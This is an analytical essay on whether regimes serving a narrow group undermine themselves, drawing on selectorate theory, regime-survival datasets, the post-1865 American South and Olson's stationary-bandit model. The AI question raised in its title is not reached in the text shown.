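# Do Regimes That Serve a Narrow Group Undermine Themselves? The Historical Evidence and What Advanced AI Could Change

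## What extractive, narrow and self-undermining mean

People have long believed that a government run for the benefit of a few harms itself as well as its subjects. On this view, it impoverishes the country, sets its own insiders against one another, provokes revolt or loses to rivals that can call on more of their people, and it eventually falls. Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge, applies the idea to the large hierarchical societies he calls Goliaths. Penguin Random House's summary of his book *Goliath’s Curse* gives one of his findings as "All Goliaths contain the seeds of their own demise." If this is right, people who live under such a government can expect it to end eventually. The belief also matters for advanced AI, which might do the work that rulers have so far needed people to do.

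Historical cases seem to support opposite answers. In South Africa a white minority barred black people from skilled work, first in the mines and by the 1920s across the whole economy, and kept most of the population from voting. Minority rule ended with the election of 1994. In North Korea the same family has held power since the 1940s, despite persistent famine and an income per head around one-twentieth of South Korea's. Some of the disagreement about cases like these is over facts, but a good deal of it comes from using one word for several things.

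### Extraction, narrowness and autocracy

Much of the current vocabulary comes from *Why Nations Fail* (2012), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Their paper *Rents and Economic Development* (2019) defines inclusive economic institutions as rules, written or unwritten, that give incentives and opportunities to a broad cross section of society. Extractive economic institutions do not provide these broadly and are meant to create rents, which are income from controlling a scarce asset or position above what is needed to keep it in use.

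Acemoglu and Robinson call political institutions inclusive only if power is broadly distributed and the state is strong enough to enforce its rules. They call them extractive if either condition is missing. This oddly puts Somalia, where a clan's adult men decide matters together and there is hardly any state, in the same category as China, where the state is strong and few people hold power. To judge whether narrow rule destroys itself, it is better to keep three things separate.

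An extractive regime is a political order whose rules move income and opportunity from most people to the group that holds power. Extraction can survive under elections. Carlos Slim acquired Mexico's telephone monopoly in 1990 under one-party rule, and the party lost the presidency in 2000. Yet the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, calculated that monopoly distortions in telecommunications still cost Mexico 1.8 per cent of GDP a year between 2005 and 2009. In *Nobel Lecture*, Acemoglu (2025) distinguishes de jure power, which comes from formal rules such as the right to vote, from de facto power, which comes from wealth, organisation or the ability to threaten violence. De facto power shapes how the formal rules work in practice.

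Narrowness concerns whose support a ruler needs. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, divide a country into nested groups: all residents, then the selectorate (those with a real say in choosing the leader), then the winning coalition (those whose support the leader must keep to stay in office), and finally the leader. A narrow regime is one whose winning coalition is a small part of the population. The leader can reward supporters with public goods, which everybody enjoys, or with private goods, which go to coalition members only. If a unit of public goods costs *p* and the coalition has *W* members, then supplying *g* public goods to the country and *z* private goods to each member costs

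*pg* + *Wz*.

The size of the coalition, *W*, largely determines whether a ruler does better by making private payments or by providing public goods. A ruler with a million to hand out can give ten thousand each to a coalition of a hundred, but only one each to a coalition of a million, where spending the money on roads and courts buys more support. A narrow coalition therefore gives a ruler a motive to extract, but it doesn't determine whether or how far the ruler acts on that motive.

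Autocracy concerns how leaders reach office. One way a government can count as autocratic in Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *New Data Set* is if its executive took power without a reasonably fair, competitive election. At least a tenth of the population must have been able to vote in that election, which they equate with about 40 per cent of adult men.

Real cases fit these terms unevenly. Singapore's founding prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, governed for thirty-one years, and his party has governed ever since. Yet income per head had reached about $82,800 by 2022, according to Shah's unpublished paper *Institutions as Insurance*. That is hard to reconcile with heavy extraction, and how narrow Singapore is depends on how much say one thinks its elections give voters. Saudi Arabia is narrow by almost any definition. *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a Harvard Growth Lab talk on the theory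 of winning coalitions, uses the royal family as the example of people with a say. Whether Saudi Arabia is also extractive is less clear, because so much of the income comes from oil and some of it reaches citizens. The answer also depends on whether one counts the foreign workers.

The slaveholding South of the United States was clearly extractive, yet it held competitive elections. Like the planters of colonial Barbados whom Acemoglu describes, Southern planters held their plantations securely, while the people they enslaved had no right even to their own labour. The enslaved were a minority across the South as a whole, so the words "most people" in the definition of extraction should not be read too literally. White men were well over half of the South's adult men, so the region would have met the 40 per cent minimum. North Korea is extractive, narrow and autocratic, which may be why it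 is so often used as an example of all three.

### Four ways to fail, and three things that can fall

People who call a regime a failure may mean that its economy stagnated, that it broke down, that a broader order replaced it, or that a rival defeated it. These outcomes often occur separately. North Korea's economy has stagnated, but its regime has not broken down. The Shah's monarchy in Iran broke down in 1979, and clerics replaced it with a new autocracy. In South Africa, a broader order replaced apartheid in 1994. The Confederacy, formed by slaveholding states that seceded from the US, lost a war to a richer and more populous opponent. Its defeat is evidence of the two sides' relative strength, but shows little about whether slavery was undermining itself.

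A regime becomes broader, or more inclusive, when it lastingly extends political rights or a protected share of income to more people. A subsidy that the ruler can cancel next year does not count. Zimbabwe widened political rights at independence in 1980, but according to Acemoglu and Robinson, the new political elite under Robert Mugabe seized wealth held by a small number of white people and rolled back those rights to protect what it had taken.

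The fall of a leader, the fall of a regime and the fall of a state are different events. When extremists assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, another officer from his inner circle took over and the regime continued. In 1979 Iran lost both its leader and its regime, but the Iranian state survived. In 1991 the Soviet Union ceased to exist as a state. Geddes and colleagues define a regime by the basic rules, formal and informal, that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. A regime breaks down when those rules change. They estimate that treating every change of leader as a change of regime understates the durability of autocracies by about half.

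Kemp writes that "the average lifespan of a state is 326 years", in a passage from *Goliath's Curse* quoted by Kirkus Reviews, and that the largest states last 155 years on average. These averages don't show how long a ruling group will last, because one state may go through several regimes.

### The argument in three premises

A regime is self-undermining if its own extraction or exclusion makes it more likely to end than it would have been under broader rule in the same place. The natural measure is the hazard rate, the chance that a regime which has survived so far ends in the next year. If that rate is a constant *h*, the chance of lasting *t* more years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. Suppose broad rule in some country would carry a hazard of 2 per cent a year and narrow rule doubles it. The chance of lasting fifty years then drops from about 36 per cent to 13 per cent, which is a large effect. But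 even at 2 per cent, only about two regimes in a thousand would last three centuries, so finding that all the narrow regimes of three hundred years ago have ended is almost no evidence that they undermined themselves.

With these terms the common belief becomes an argument with three premises:

1. Narrow or extractive rule damages the economy, the unity of the ruling group or the regime's standing against other states.
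2. That damage raises the hazard of breakdown.
3. What follows the breakdown is broader.

Each can be false while the other two are true. The damage may never appear, or may take so long that the prediction becomes empty. In *Acemoglu and Robinson on Why Nations Fail* (2012), in The American Interest, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama pointed to China, which had been the fastest-growing large country for three decades under what he called a non-transparent oligarchy. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that such "extractive growth" peters out, as it did in the Soviet Union after the 1970s, because somebody eventually uses unchecked power against the economy. They may be right about China, but they give no date, and Fukuyama noted that Rome's power and wealth kept growing for two centuries after Augustus ended the Republic.

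Damage may also fail to shorten a regime's life, and can even lengthen it. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, free assembly and a free press make people more productive but also make it easier for them to organise a revolt. A ruler who suppresses both makes the country poorer but is harder to overthrow. Acemoglu and Robinson, whom people often cite for the view that extraction dooms a regime, actually describe the pairing of extractive politics with extractive economics as very stable, because the powerful use the income they collect to stay in power. In their account, only a large shock dislodges such an order, and mixed cases, such as China's combination of narrow politics and fairly open markets, are unstable.

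The regime that replaces a narrow one may be no broader. Acemoglu and Robinson think China is more likely to return to full extraction than to open up. They use an older phrase, the "iron law of oligarchy", for revolts in which a new elite replaces the old one and keeps the same rules. They see a broad coalition as the way out of this pattern, because its leaders have to promise things that appeal to everyone in it. Geddes and colleagues find that more than half of autocratic breakdowns since the Second World War have led to another autocracy, so the premise that a broader regime will follow needs its own evidence.

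### Circular labels and famous collapses

Analysts can easily call a regime extractive because it failed. Fukuyama's main complaint in The American Interest was that the categories are too broad to rule anything out. Most societies have both inclusive and extractive institutions, so an analyst can credit growth to the inclusive ones and blame stagnation on the extractive ones after the fact. *Why Nations Fail* counts England after 1688 as starting to become inclusive, although well under a tenth of its people could vote. A reviewer at the development site Devpolicy made the same point by imagining an alternative history in which defenders of the theory could still cite the ouster of Mali's dictatorship and Singapore's "suspiciously low rate of electoral turnover". The economist Jeffrey Sachs, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, objected that *Why Nations Fail* never defines its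 key variables precisely.

This objection is partly unfair to Acemoglu and Robinson, whose academic papers do use measures, including an index of the risk that a government will seize private property. But it does apply to most casual uses of "extractive". The remedy is to classify a regime by its rules before looking at how it turned out. Those rules include who may own land, enter a trade, leave an employer or vote, and the classification should also consider whose defection would bring the ruler down.

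The other mistake is to draw conclusions only from famous collapses. Penguin, Kemp's British publisher, blames inequality, extractive institutions, corruption and over-expansion "in every case", from ancient Rome to the British Empire. Even if that were true of every society that fell, it would not be evidence that extraction caused the collapses unless extraction was less common among societies that survived.

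*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), by the political scientist Barbara Geddes, shows how much the choice of cases can matter. Geddes tested a well-known theory of revolution by the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who had drawn mainly on France, Russia and China and had argued that foreign military pressure played a leading part in setting revolutions off. Geddes looked instead at Latin American countries that, in her judgment, had the social structure the theory requires, with landowners who had their own wealth and political power, and self-governing peasant villages. She counted as foreign pressure only a lost war with invasion or loss of territory, and allowed twenty years for a revolution to follow. Of eight such defeats, only one was followed by a revolution, in Bolivia, which lost a war in 1935 and had its revolution in 1952. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979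 had revolutions without such a defeat beforehand. Geddes did not think she had refuted Skocpol, since her cases were not a random sample and her measure of threat was crude, but the strong link between foreign pressure and revolution in Skocpol's three cases was mostly absent from hers.

She also warned that a study's conclusion can depend on the year its data end. The economist Albert Hirschman argued from Chilean figures ending in 1961 that countries learn in time to control inflation, but Chile's later figures contradicted him. Studies of narrow regimes run the same risk, since the end date can make a regime look either more or less successful than it was. Ethiopia's prime minister Meles Zenawi died in 2012, after twenty-one years in office and average growth that Shah puts at 10.6 per cent. His government looked at that point like proof that narrow rule can deliver, but civil war followed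 within the decade.

### What a fair test would compare

A fair test would start from a list of regimes chosen without regard to whether or how they fell. Regimes still in power would be counted as having lasted at least as long as they have so far. The test would score extraction and narrowness separately, using the rules in force at the start of each period. It would then compare the chance of falling in a given year between narrower and broader regimes of similar age and wealth that faced similar enemies. It would also record separately whether the economy had stagnated, whether a foreign power toppled the regime, and what came next.

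The hardest part is telling whether extraction makes rulers lose power or whether rulers extract more because they expect to lose it. In the model Shah sketches, a ruler who expects to lose power soon has little reason to invest in courts or a rule of succession, because someone else will enjoy the benefit. Such a ruler might well take more in the meantime. The regimes about to fall would then be the most extractive, even if extraction had done nothing to bring them down. A convincing study therefore needs regimes that became narrow for reasons unrelated to how secure their rulers already felt, and there are few of those in history.

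## How long narrow regimes last and what replaces them

The available datasets are far from sufficient for the test just described, but they record when regimes began and ended, so they can show how long narrow regimes have lasted and what came after them.

### Autocracies since 1946

Geddes and colleagues followed 280 autocratic regimes that held power at some time between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people. The median regime lasted 14 years. About 45 per cent of leadership changes also ended the regime.

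How long a regime lasted depended a good deal on who ran it. Geddes and colleagues distinguish rule by a party, by the officer corps, by a royal family and by a single dictator whom neither a party nor the officers can restrain. They call the last type personalist. Military and personalist regimes lasted a median of only eight years. Party regimes and monarchies usually lasted longer, with lifetimes similar to those of entire unbroken periods of autocracy, which have a median of 23 years in one widely used dataset. About 2 per cent of monarchies fell in any given year, compared with about 13 per cent of military regimes.

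Yearly rates like these convert easily into expected lifetimes. A regime that faces a constant hazard *h* will last 1/*h* years on average. The 280 regimes held power for 4,587 years in total during the period, and 54 of them were still there in 2010, so 226 had ended. That gives

*h* = 226 / 4,587 ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 per cent a year, and an expected lifetime of about 20 years. At that rate half of the regimes would have ended after 14 years, which agrees with the observed median. The average is higher because a few regimes last a very long time. By the same sum, an average monarchy would last fifty years and an average military regime less than eight.

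The number of people a ruler has to please doesn't explain this ordering. A royal family and a military junta are both small groups, yet monarchies lasted longest and military regimes were among the shortest-lived. Part of the monarchies' advantage may be selection, since some of them had already survived two world wars that ended many others. The data also include only nineteen monarchies, twelve of which fell, so a few more revolutions would have changed the rate noticeably. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that narrower regimes end sooner.

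### Regimes since the French Revolution

Geddes and colleagues measured the lifetimes of autocracies only, so their figures cannot show whether broader regimes last longer. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig 2018) includes democracies and goes back to 1789, covering more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries, colonies and semi-independent territories.

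Djuve and colleagues also identify new regimes more readily. They split Iran under the two Pahlavi shahs, from 1925 to 1979, at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of 1953, while Geddes and colleagues treat the whole period as one regime. For the countries and years that both datasets cover, Geddes and colleagues count 487 regimes, including democracies, and Djuve and colleagues count 925. The average regime therefore lasts about half as long under Djuve and colleagues' definition, and a figure such as "autocracies last about twenty years" depends partly on the definition used.

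Military coups, palace coups and coups by party insiders together ended more regimes than anything else. It was also very common for rulers to guide the end of their own regime, for example by turning a monarchy into a republic or changing the rules of succession. Popular uprisings ended fewer regimes than either coups or these changes by rulers.

Regime breakdowns came in waves. About a fifth of all regimes broke down in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe, compared with between 1 and 5 per cent a year from 1880 to the First World War. Events outside any one regime must explain much of this variation. Any test of whether regimes undermine themselves has to allow for such events, because a regime that fell in a year like 1848 might have survived with the same institutions in a year like 1900.

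Djuve and colleagues estimated a regime's chance of breaking down in the next year from its score on an index of electoral democracy, controlling for its income, growth, population, region and age, as well as the calendar year. Regimes in the middle of the index broke down more often than the most autocratic or most democratic ones. One explanation they discuss is that a partly open regime represses too little to deter its opponents but gives them too few legal ways to compete for power.

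The two ends of the index are not equally safe, however. If *D* is a regime's score, from 0 for a complete autocracy to 1 for a complete democracy, the estimate for 1789 to 2014 adds

5.0*D* − 8.2*D*²

to the log-odds of breakdown (the logarithm of the chance of ending divided by the chance of surviving). This expression peaks at a score of about 0.3, where the odds of breakdown are roughly twice what they are at 0. At a score of 0.9 they are only about an eighth of what they are at 0. So a complete autocracy is safer than a half-open regime but a good deal less safe than a firm democracy. The exact size of the gap deserves some caution, because a formula with a single squared term has to be symmetrical about its peak, and the democratic end simply lies further away from it.

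*Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022) similarly estimates from simulations that a full democracy lasts about three times as long on average as a full autocracy. Fewer than 1 per cent of the simulated autocracies survive beyond 287 years, and the equivalent figure for democracies is 1,450 years. No democracy has existed for nearly that long, so the 1,450-year figure is extrapolated from changes over a much shorter period.

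These results give some support to the view that narrow rule is less durable than broad rule. They also suggest why a ruler might still keep a regime narrow. If the estimates from Djuve and colleagues described what happens to a single regime as it opens up, its odds of breaking down would rise at first and return to their starting level only once its score passed 0.6. A ruler who expected to lose power before then would have little reason to start opening up.

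In a regime with contested elections, Djuve and colleagues count the extension of the vote from men to all adults as the breakdown of the old regime and the start of a new one. Some of the instability in the middle of the index therefore comes from regimes becoming more inclusive. The inverted U is in fact much steeper for changes that rulers guided than for coups, and it disappears for regimes that ended through wars between states.

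### Why old states fall more often

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer, an ecologist at Wageningen University, and his colleagues applied the statistics that medical researchers use for human lifespans to 324 states that had ended by 1800. A state's risk of ending rose for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), they found the same pattern in a second database of 291 societies and suggest extractive institutions as one possible cause, alongside growing inequality, conflict within elites and environmental damage.

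The risk could rise with age because extraction slowly destroys a state, but it could also rise because soil wears out or crowded cities breed more disease. To implicate extraction, one would have to show that states which extracted more aged faster, and nobody can show that with these data. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024), the larger collection from which the 324 states come, defines a state as a set of institutions that "coercively extract resources" from a population and impose rules on it. Every state in the collection is therefore extractive by definition, which leaves no non-extractive states for comparison.

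The kinds of ending also vary. Kemp counts complete collapses, but also Rome's change from republic to empire and the replacement of one Chinese dynasty by another, after which officials often went on collecting taxes much as before. The collection doesn't record causes. Scheffer says in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) that how a state was organised made very little difference to its chances of survival. If he is right, this is weak evidence against the idea that narrow government shortened the lives of premodern states, though few of those states had broad government by modern standards.

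Other studies don't find that the risk of ending rises with age. Kemp cites Samuel Arbesman's earlier study of 42 ancient empires, which found the same risk at every age. Djuve and colleagues note that modern regimes are typically most fragile when they are young, the opposite of Scheffer's pattern. Part of the difference is that a state can outlive several regimes. Another part may come from Kemp's inclusion rules, which require institutions that could work without the ruler's charisma. A conqueror's realm that fell apart when he died might not have qualified, and leaving out such cases makes young states look safer than they were.

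The average hazard among states can also change with age when no individual state's hazard does. Suppose half the states have a constant hazard of 5 per cent a year and the other half a constant 1 per cent. The average starts at 3 per cent. After fifty years most of the fragile states have gone, and the average among the survivors has fallen to about 1.5 per cent. This sorting could account for the fragility of young modern regimes, and perhaps for the levelling-off after two centuries in Scheffer's data. It couldn't produce the earlier rise, because it only lowers the average. The rise therefore reflects either real ageing or short-lived states missing from the data. Either way, Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* goes further than the evidence when it warns that the same mechanisms still threaten modern societies.

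None of these three collections measures how much a regime extracts. The two modern ones record how leaders reach office and who keeps them there, which is a fair guide to how narrow a regime is but not to how much it extracts. They put a monarchy that shares its oil income widely in the same category as one that keeps it all. The modern collections also treat each country as a single unit, so they miss narrow regimes that governed only part of a country.

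### What follows a breakdown

More than half of the autocracies that fell after 1946 gave way to another autocracy. Over the whole period, only military regimes were more likely to give way to democracy than to a new autocracy. Democracy became a more likely outcome after the Cold War. Using figures since 1990, Geddes and colleagues estimate that about two in three party regimes that fall will give way to democracy, as will about half of personalist regimes. Monarchies have the worst record. Of eight countries where an autocratic monarchy ended, only Nepal became a democracy. Muammar Gaddafi took power in Libya, and civil war followed in Ethiopia, Yemen and Afghanistan.

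Whether democracy follows depends even more on how the regime ends. Democracy followed in fewer than one in five cases when force brought the regime down, whether through a coup, an uprising, an insurgency or an invasion, but in nearly three-quarters of cases when the regime lost an election or its own leaders changed the rules. The forced endings include the uprisings by an oppressed population that people often picture when they expect narrow rule to end itself.

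Rulers' fears about their own fate help to explain this. Among the leaders of party regimes, 80 per cent escaped exile, prison and death when democracy followed, compared with 36 per cent when another autocracy did. For personalist dictators, the figures were only 36 and 16 per cent. A party leader who expects to lose power has good reason to negotiate, whereas a dictator with no party to protect him has less to gain and may fight on. Geddes and colleagues warn that they haven't controlled for other differences between countries, and the same conditions may allow both a peaceful exit and democracy.

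A new democracy doesn't necessarily serve a broad group. Geddes and colleagues record that a competitive election took place and that the winner took office, but an old elite may still control who can own land, go to school or leave an employer.

### How an elite can lose the vote and keep its power

Early in the twentieth century, the sociologist Robert Michels studied socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats, because parties committed to equality should have been the least likely to be ruled by a few. He found that a few people ruled them too. Thousands of members cannot decide everything in a meeting, so they appoint full-time officials. These officials come to know the business better than anyone else, control the money and the party newspapers, and gain positions they want to keep. Michels called this tendency the iron law of oligarchy. It implies that even a movement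 that overthrows a narrow regime will soon develop its own ruling group. Ruling groups need not be equally harmful, however, since officials who have to win elections still need to offer voters something.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions*, study a related problem, in which the old elite itself survives a change in the rules. They start from the Italian theorist Gaetano Mosca's remark that each member of the majority "stands alone before the totality of the organized minority". A few hundred landowners can agree on a plan and share its cost much more easily than a million labourers.

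In their model, landowners and workers compete every year over whether wages will be set by an open market or held down by coercion. The landowners can spend money on de facto power, for instance on bribes, lobbying or hired gunmen. If they spend *S* in total, each unit of money buys them φ units of power. The workers' strength, ω, varies from year to year with luck. Under democracy they also have an extra advantage, η, because they can vote and organise openly. The landowners win under democracy if

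φ*S* − η > ω,

and under dictatorship if φ*S* > ω.

Each landowner spends until one more unit of money brings in exactly one unit of expected gain. In the simplest version, whoever wins decides both this year's wages and next year's political system, so a win is worth the same to the landowners under either system. They therefore spend an extra η/φ under democracy, which keeps their chance of winning the same. As a result, they are just as likely to hold wages down as before, even though the workers have gained real legal power.

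Acemoglu and Robinson get a stronger result, which they call captured democracy, by assuming that it takes more power to overthrow a constitution than to change the rules on wages. Landowners in a democracy then have a second reason to spend, because the money also gives them a chance of overthrowing it. Under dictatorship, they already have more power than they need to control the constitution, so extra spending seldom changes who controls it. The outcome is a democracy that may last a long time, in which coerced labour is even more likely than under dictatorship.

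That last result depends on an assumption about how the workers' luck is distributed, and Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that under other assumptions coercion may be no more common in a democracy. The workers must also value democracy for its own sake, or they would have no reason to defend a system that leaves them worse off. And if the advantage η is large enough, the landowners give up and democracy becomes permanent. The model shows how capture could happen, but we need historical evidence to know how often it does.

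### The American South after 1865

The American South is the case Acemoglu and Robinson work out most fully. Defeat in the Civil War ended slavery there, and freed men gained the vote. Yet the economy changed surprisingly little, they argue in *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas*. Planters tried and failed to bring back gangs of field workers, but the region still depended on large plantations and badly paid, uneducated labour. Income per head fell from about 70 per cent of the national average before the war to about half, and stayed there until the 1940s.

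The planters had kept their land. President Andrew Johnson blocked a proposal to give freed slaves forty acres each, and Congressman George Julian asked what use abolition would be "if the old agricultural basis of aristocratic power shall remain". Using census records for part of Alabama, the historian Jonathan Wiener found that 18 of the 25 largest landowners in 1870 came from families that had belonged to the planter elite in 1860.

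They used their wealth and position much as in the model. Alabama's legislature passed laws against vagrancy and against "enticing" workers away from their employers, which made it harder for freed people to look for better wages. The Ku Klux Klan terrorised those who tried to leave. Republican politicians could still compete for power in the South while federal troops remained, but the troops withdrew in 1877 as part of a national political bargain. Southern states then used poll taxes and literacy tests to take the vote away from black men and many poor white men, and the Democratic Party ruled almost unopposed. Schooling suffered too, since educated workers could leave more easily. By 1900 all but two states outside the South had made school compulsory, but Kentucky was the only Southern state that had.

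The economic historian Gavin Wright thinks plantations lasted because their owners managed to hold on to the land. He rejects the alternative explanation that plantations survived because they were efficient, because family farms could grow cotton just as well.

The "captured democracy" model fits this history only in part. In the model, the elite gets its way while the democratic rules stay in place. That describes the years just after the war reasonably well, but the old elite then used its de facto power to recover de jure power. Poll taxes and literacy tests changed the rules, and after that most black Southerners did not live in a democracy.

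The Southern order kept the region poor for three generations, the kind of damage the argument's first premise predicts. Yet it lasted almost ninety years after the troops left, several times as long as the median autocracy in the data from Geddes and colleagues. By the time it gave way, the Great Depression had weakened Southern politicians' resistance to federal programmes. Black workers had been leaving in large numbers since the 1940s, and by the end of the 1950s machines picked half of the cotton in the main growing states. Planters therefore found it harder to keep workers and needed them less. A mass civil rights movement, the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools and the federal laws of 1964 and 1965 then broke the system of exclusion. Poverty may have helped end the system by driving people away, but much of the pressure came from outside the South.

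Acemoglu and Robinson find similar patterns elsewhere, although they say these cases illustrate their model and do not test it. In Liberia, the descendants of freed American slaves set themselves up as an elite over the indigenous population. Their True Whig Party dominated the country from 1877 until a coup in 1980, although these descendants made up no more than about 5 per cent of the population. In Colombia, a new left-wing party, the Unión Patriótica, won 14 seats in the national legislature in 1986. Within a few years more than 500 of its members had been murdered, and the two old parties stayed in power.

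Their evidence from Central America is weaker. They report that 48 presidents descended from a single sixteenth-century conquistador, 25 of them in Costa Rica. But one man can have a huge number of descendants after four centuries, so the figure means little unless we know how many ordinary Costa Ricans also descend from him. Costa Rica is also the region's most durable democracy, so a well-connected political class evidently doesn't rule out fairly broad government.

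### Breaks that lasted

In the model, reformers can stop an old elite from recovering its position in two ways. They can make its money less useful in politics, for example by suppressing private violence and protecting new parties. Or they can reduce the income the elite gets from coercion, so that it has less to fight for. Industry can also reduce this income if it competes with landowners for workers and forces wages up.

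Acemoglu and Robinson cite England after 1688 as a lasting break from narrow rule. Parliament's supporters removed James II and gave Parliament a much larger role in government. Economic resources also shifted, so the monarchy could not simply buy back the power it had lost. But this was a change among the powerful, and most adults in England could not vote in parliamentary elections until 1918. Resilience calls the episode an elite coup that later generations recast as a glorious revolution.

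South Korea went further in taking away the old elite's livelihood. In 1950 its government began to enforce a limit of about three hectares on the farmland a household could own, and it sold the surplus to the tenants who worked it. Landlords were paid in bonds that lost most of their value to wartime inflation, and they never recovered their position. The reform was close to what Julian had wanted for the American South. But political rights did not follow quickly. Generals seized power in 1961, and South Korea had no lasting democracy until 1987.

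## Whether extraction weakens a regime by slowing the economy

Extraction can bring down a regime through the economy only if it leaves the country poorer than it would otherwise be and the lost income or growth makes the regime more likely to fall. A ruler who foresaw this would have good reason to extract less, and the best-known economic theory of autocracy explains why some rulers hold back.

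### Roving and stationary bandits

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson starts from a puzzle about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily, yet most people there apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army suppressed.

A roving bandit takes everything he can, because the next gang will take anything he leaves. People who expect to be robbed of whatever they produce soon produce very little. If one bandit settles down, drives the others away and takes a regular share as tax, his subjects have a reason to work and save because they can count on keeping the rest. He also gains from whatever makes them more productive. A ruler who collects a third of any extra income will pay for a road if it adds at least three times its cost to national income, because he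 gets a third of the increase.

Olson applies the same reasoning to any group that can redirect income to itself. The smaller the group's share of the national income, the more economic damage it will accept. A typical American lobby represents less than 1 per cent of the country's earning power, so it has no reason to stop redirecting income until society loses about a hundred times what the lobby's members gain.

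McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, extends a formal model of this idea that he and Olson published in 1996. The crucial quantity in it is the share of the private economy that the rulers themselves own. A simple example shows why. Suppose a country produces 100 units without taxes and 100(1 − *t*) at a tax rate of *t*, because people work and invest less as the rate rises. The ruling group keeps all the tax and also earns a share *s* of the income that remains in the market. Its total income is

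100(1 − *t*)[*t* + *s*(1 − *t*)],

which is highest when

*t* = (1 − 2*s*) / (2(1 − *s*)).

| Ruling group's share of market income | Its best tax rate | National output | Its total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| One quarter | 33% | 67 | 33 |
| One half | 0% | 100 | 50 |

A ruler with no business of his own therefore halves the country's output. A group that earns half of all market income takes nothing through taxes, because it would lose more market income than it would gain in tax revenue.

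Narrow rule makes the country poorer in this example, but it doesn't weaken the ruler. A tax rate of 50 per cent gives him the most revenue he can get, which he can spend on soldiers and supporters. Output is low, but nothing makes it fall further from year to year. The model doesn't show how long such a ruler would last, because McGuire assumes that he stays in power indefinitely without spending anything to do so, and leaves out conflicts inside the government. In McGuire's later version, where people choose how much to work, a selfish autocrat may even provide more public capital than a benevolent government would, to make up for some of the income that his taxes destroy.

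### Rulers who damage their own economies

A patient, secure and well-informed ruler should stop extracting once it starts to reduce his revenue. Rulers who go further need some other reason, and Olson stresses a short time horizon. A ruler who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it will yield that year. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and yields 5 a year in tax. If the regime faces a yearly risk *h* of falling, it can expect to collect 5/*h* from the mill before it falls, ignoring interest. In data from Geddes and colleagues, the yearly risk is 2 per cent for monarchies, which gives an expected 250 in tax, so a monarch does better to leave the mill alone. For military regimes the risk is 13 per cent and the expected tax only about 38, so a military ruler does better to seize it.

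A ruler's promise not to seize property helps only a little, because no court in an autocracy can hold him to it. Subjects who suspect that he or his successor may turn greedy will invest less from the start. Olson thought this was why people had good reason to mean it when they wished the king a long life, and why hereditary succession could benefit a country even though a king's son was almost never the best person for the job. He also predicted that rapid growth under a capable dictator would last only one or two reigns.

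Shah's figures fit this prediction fairly well. Autocracies grew by at least 5 per cent a year in 29 per cent of the country-decades he examined, so fast growth under narrow rule is common. But fewer than half of 116 sustained periods of growth survived a change of leader. In cases like these, insecurity may be hurting the economy, while the economy may be doing little to make the regime insecure.

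Rulers may also want things other than revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the settled bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. Mao's Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly, led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people after 1958. No ruler interested only in tax receipts would have chosen that. Olson allows for rulers who spend heavily on armies and prestige, but such rulers would still want a productive country to pay for them. This is a good objection to the claim that settled rulers restrain themselves, but it gives less support to the belief that destructive rulers fall, since Mao led China until he died in 1976.

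*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) describes another reason a ruler may block an innovation, even if he could tax the proceeds. New technology makes a country richer, but it can also weaken whatever keeps him in power. Railways and factories bring people into cities, create new fortunes and give outsiders the means to organise.

Whether a ruler gains by blocking an innovation depends on how much it would add to his income and to his risk of losing power. A yearly income of *R* is worth about *R*/(*r* + *h*) to a ruler who discounts the future at a rate *r* and has a yearly chance *h* of losing power. Suppose he collects 50 a year, discounts at 5 per cent and has a 2 per cent chance of losing power in any year. His position is worth 50/0.07, or about 714. If railways would raise his income to 60 but double that chance to 4 per cent, his position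 would be worth 60/0.09, or about 667, and he would refuse to build them. A ruler who discounted the future at 20 per cent would accept, because the extra income starts at once and he gives less weight to what he might lose later. Patience can therefore make a ruler more hostile to railways, even though it discourages him from seizing mills.

Acemoglu and Robinson expect rulers who are only moderately secure to obstruct innovation most. Rulers who face strong political competition have to innovate or lose office, while very secure rulers can accept the risk. In the example, a ruler whose risk of losing office would rise only from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent would welcome the railway. Their historical cases include Austria-Hungary and Russia in the early nineteenth century, where monarchs held back railways because they feared what industry would do to the social order. Russia changed course after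 it lost the Crimean War in 1856, when backwardness had also become a danger.

Blocking of this kind harms the country but helps the ruler keep power. The ruler in the example keeps his country poorer and faces half the hazard he would have faced in a richer one. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith reach a similar result for rulers who suppress a free press. In both cases, the policy that keeps the ruler in power also harms the economy, and only some further danger, such as a stronger foreign rival, would make that economic loss a threat to him.

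### Peru, Congo and Java

Rich countries tend to protect property and contracts much better than poor ones. Acemoglu notes that average income in the twelve richest countries is about 63 times that in the eleven poorest, and that an index of the rule of law is strongly correlated with income. But rich countries can also afford better courts, so he and his co-authors used the diseases that European colonists faced to separate cause from effect. Where death rates were high, few Europeans settled, and colonial powers more often set up institutions to extract labour and resources. Those former colonies are poorer today. The economist David Albouy has disputed the mortality figures behind this result, and diseases might affect income in other ways, so comparisons between neighbouring places are easier to interpret.

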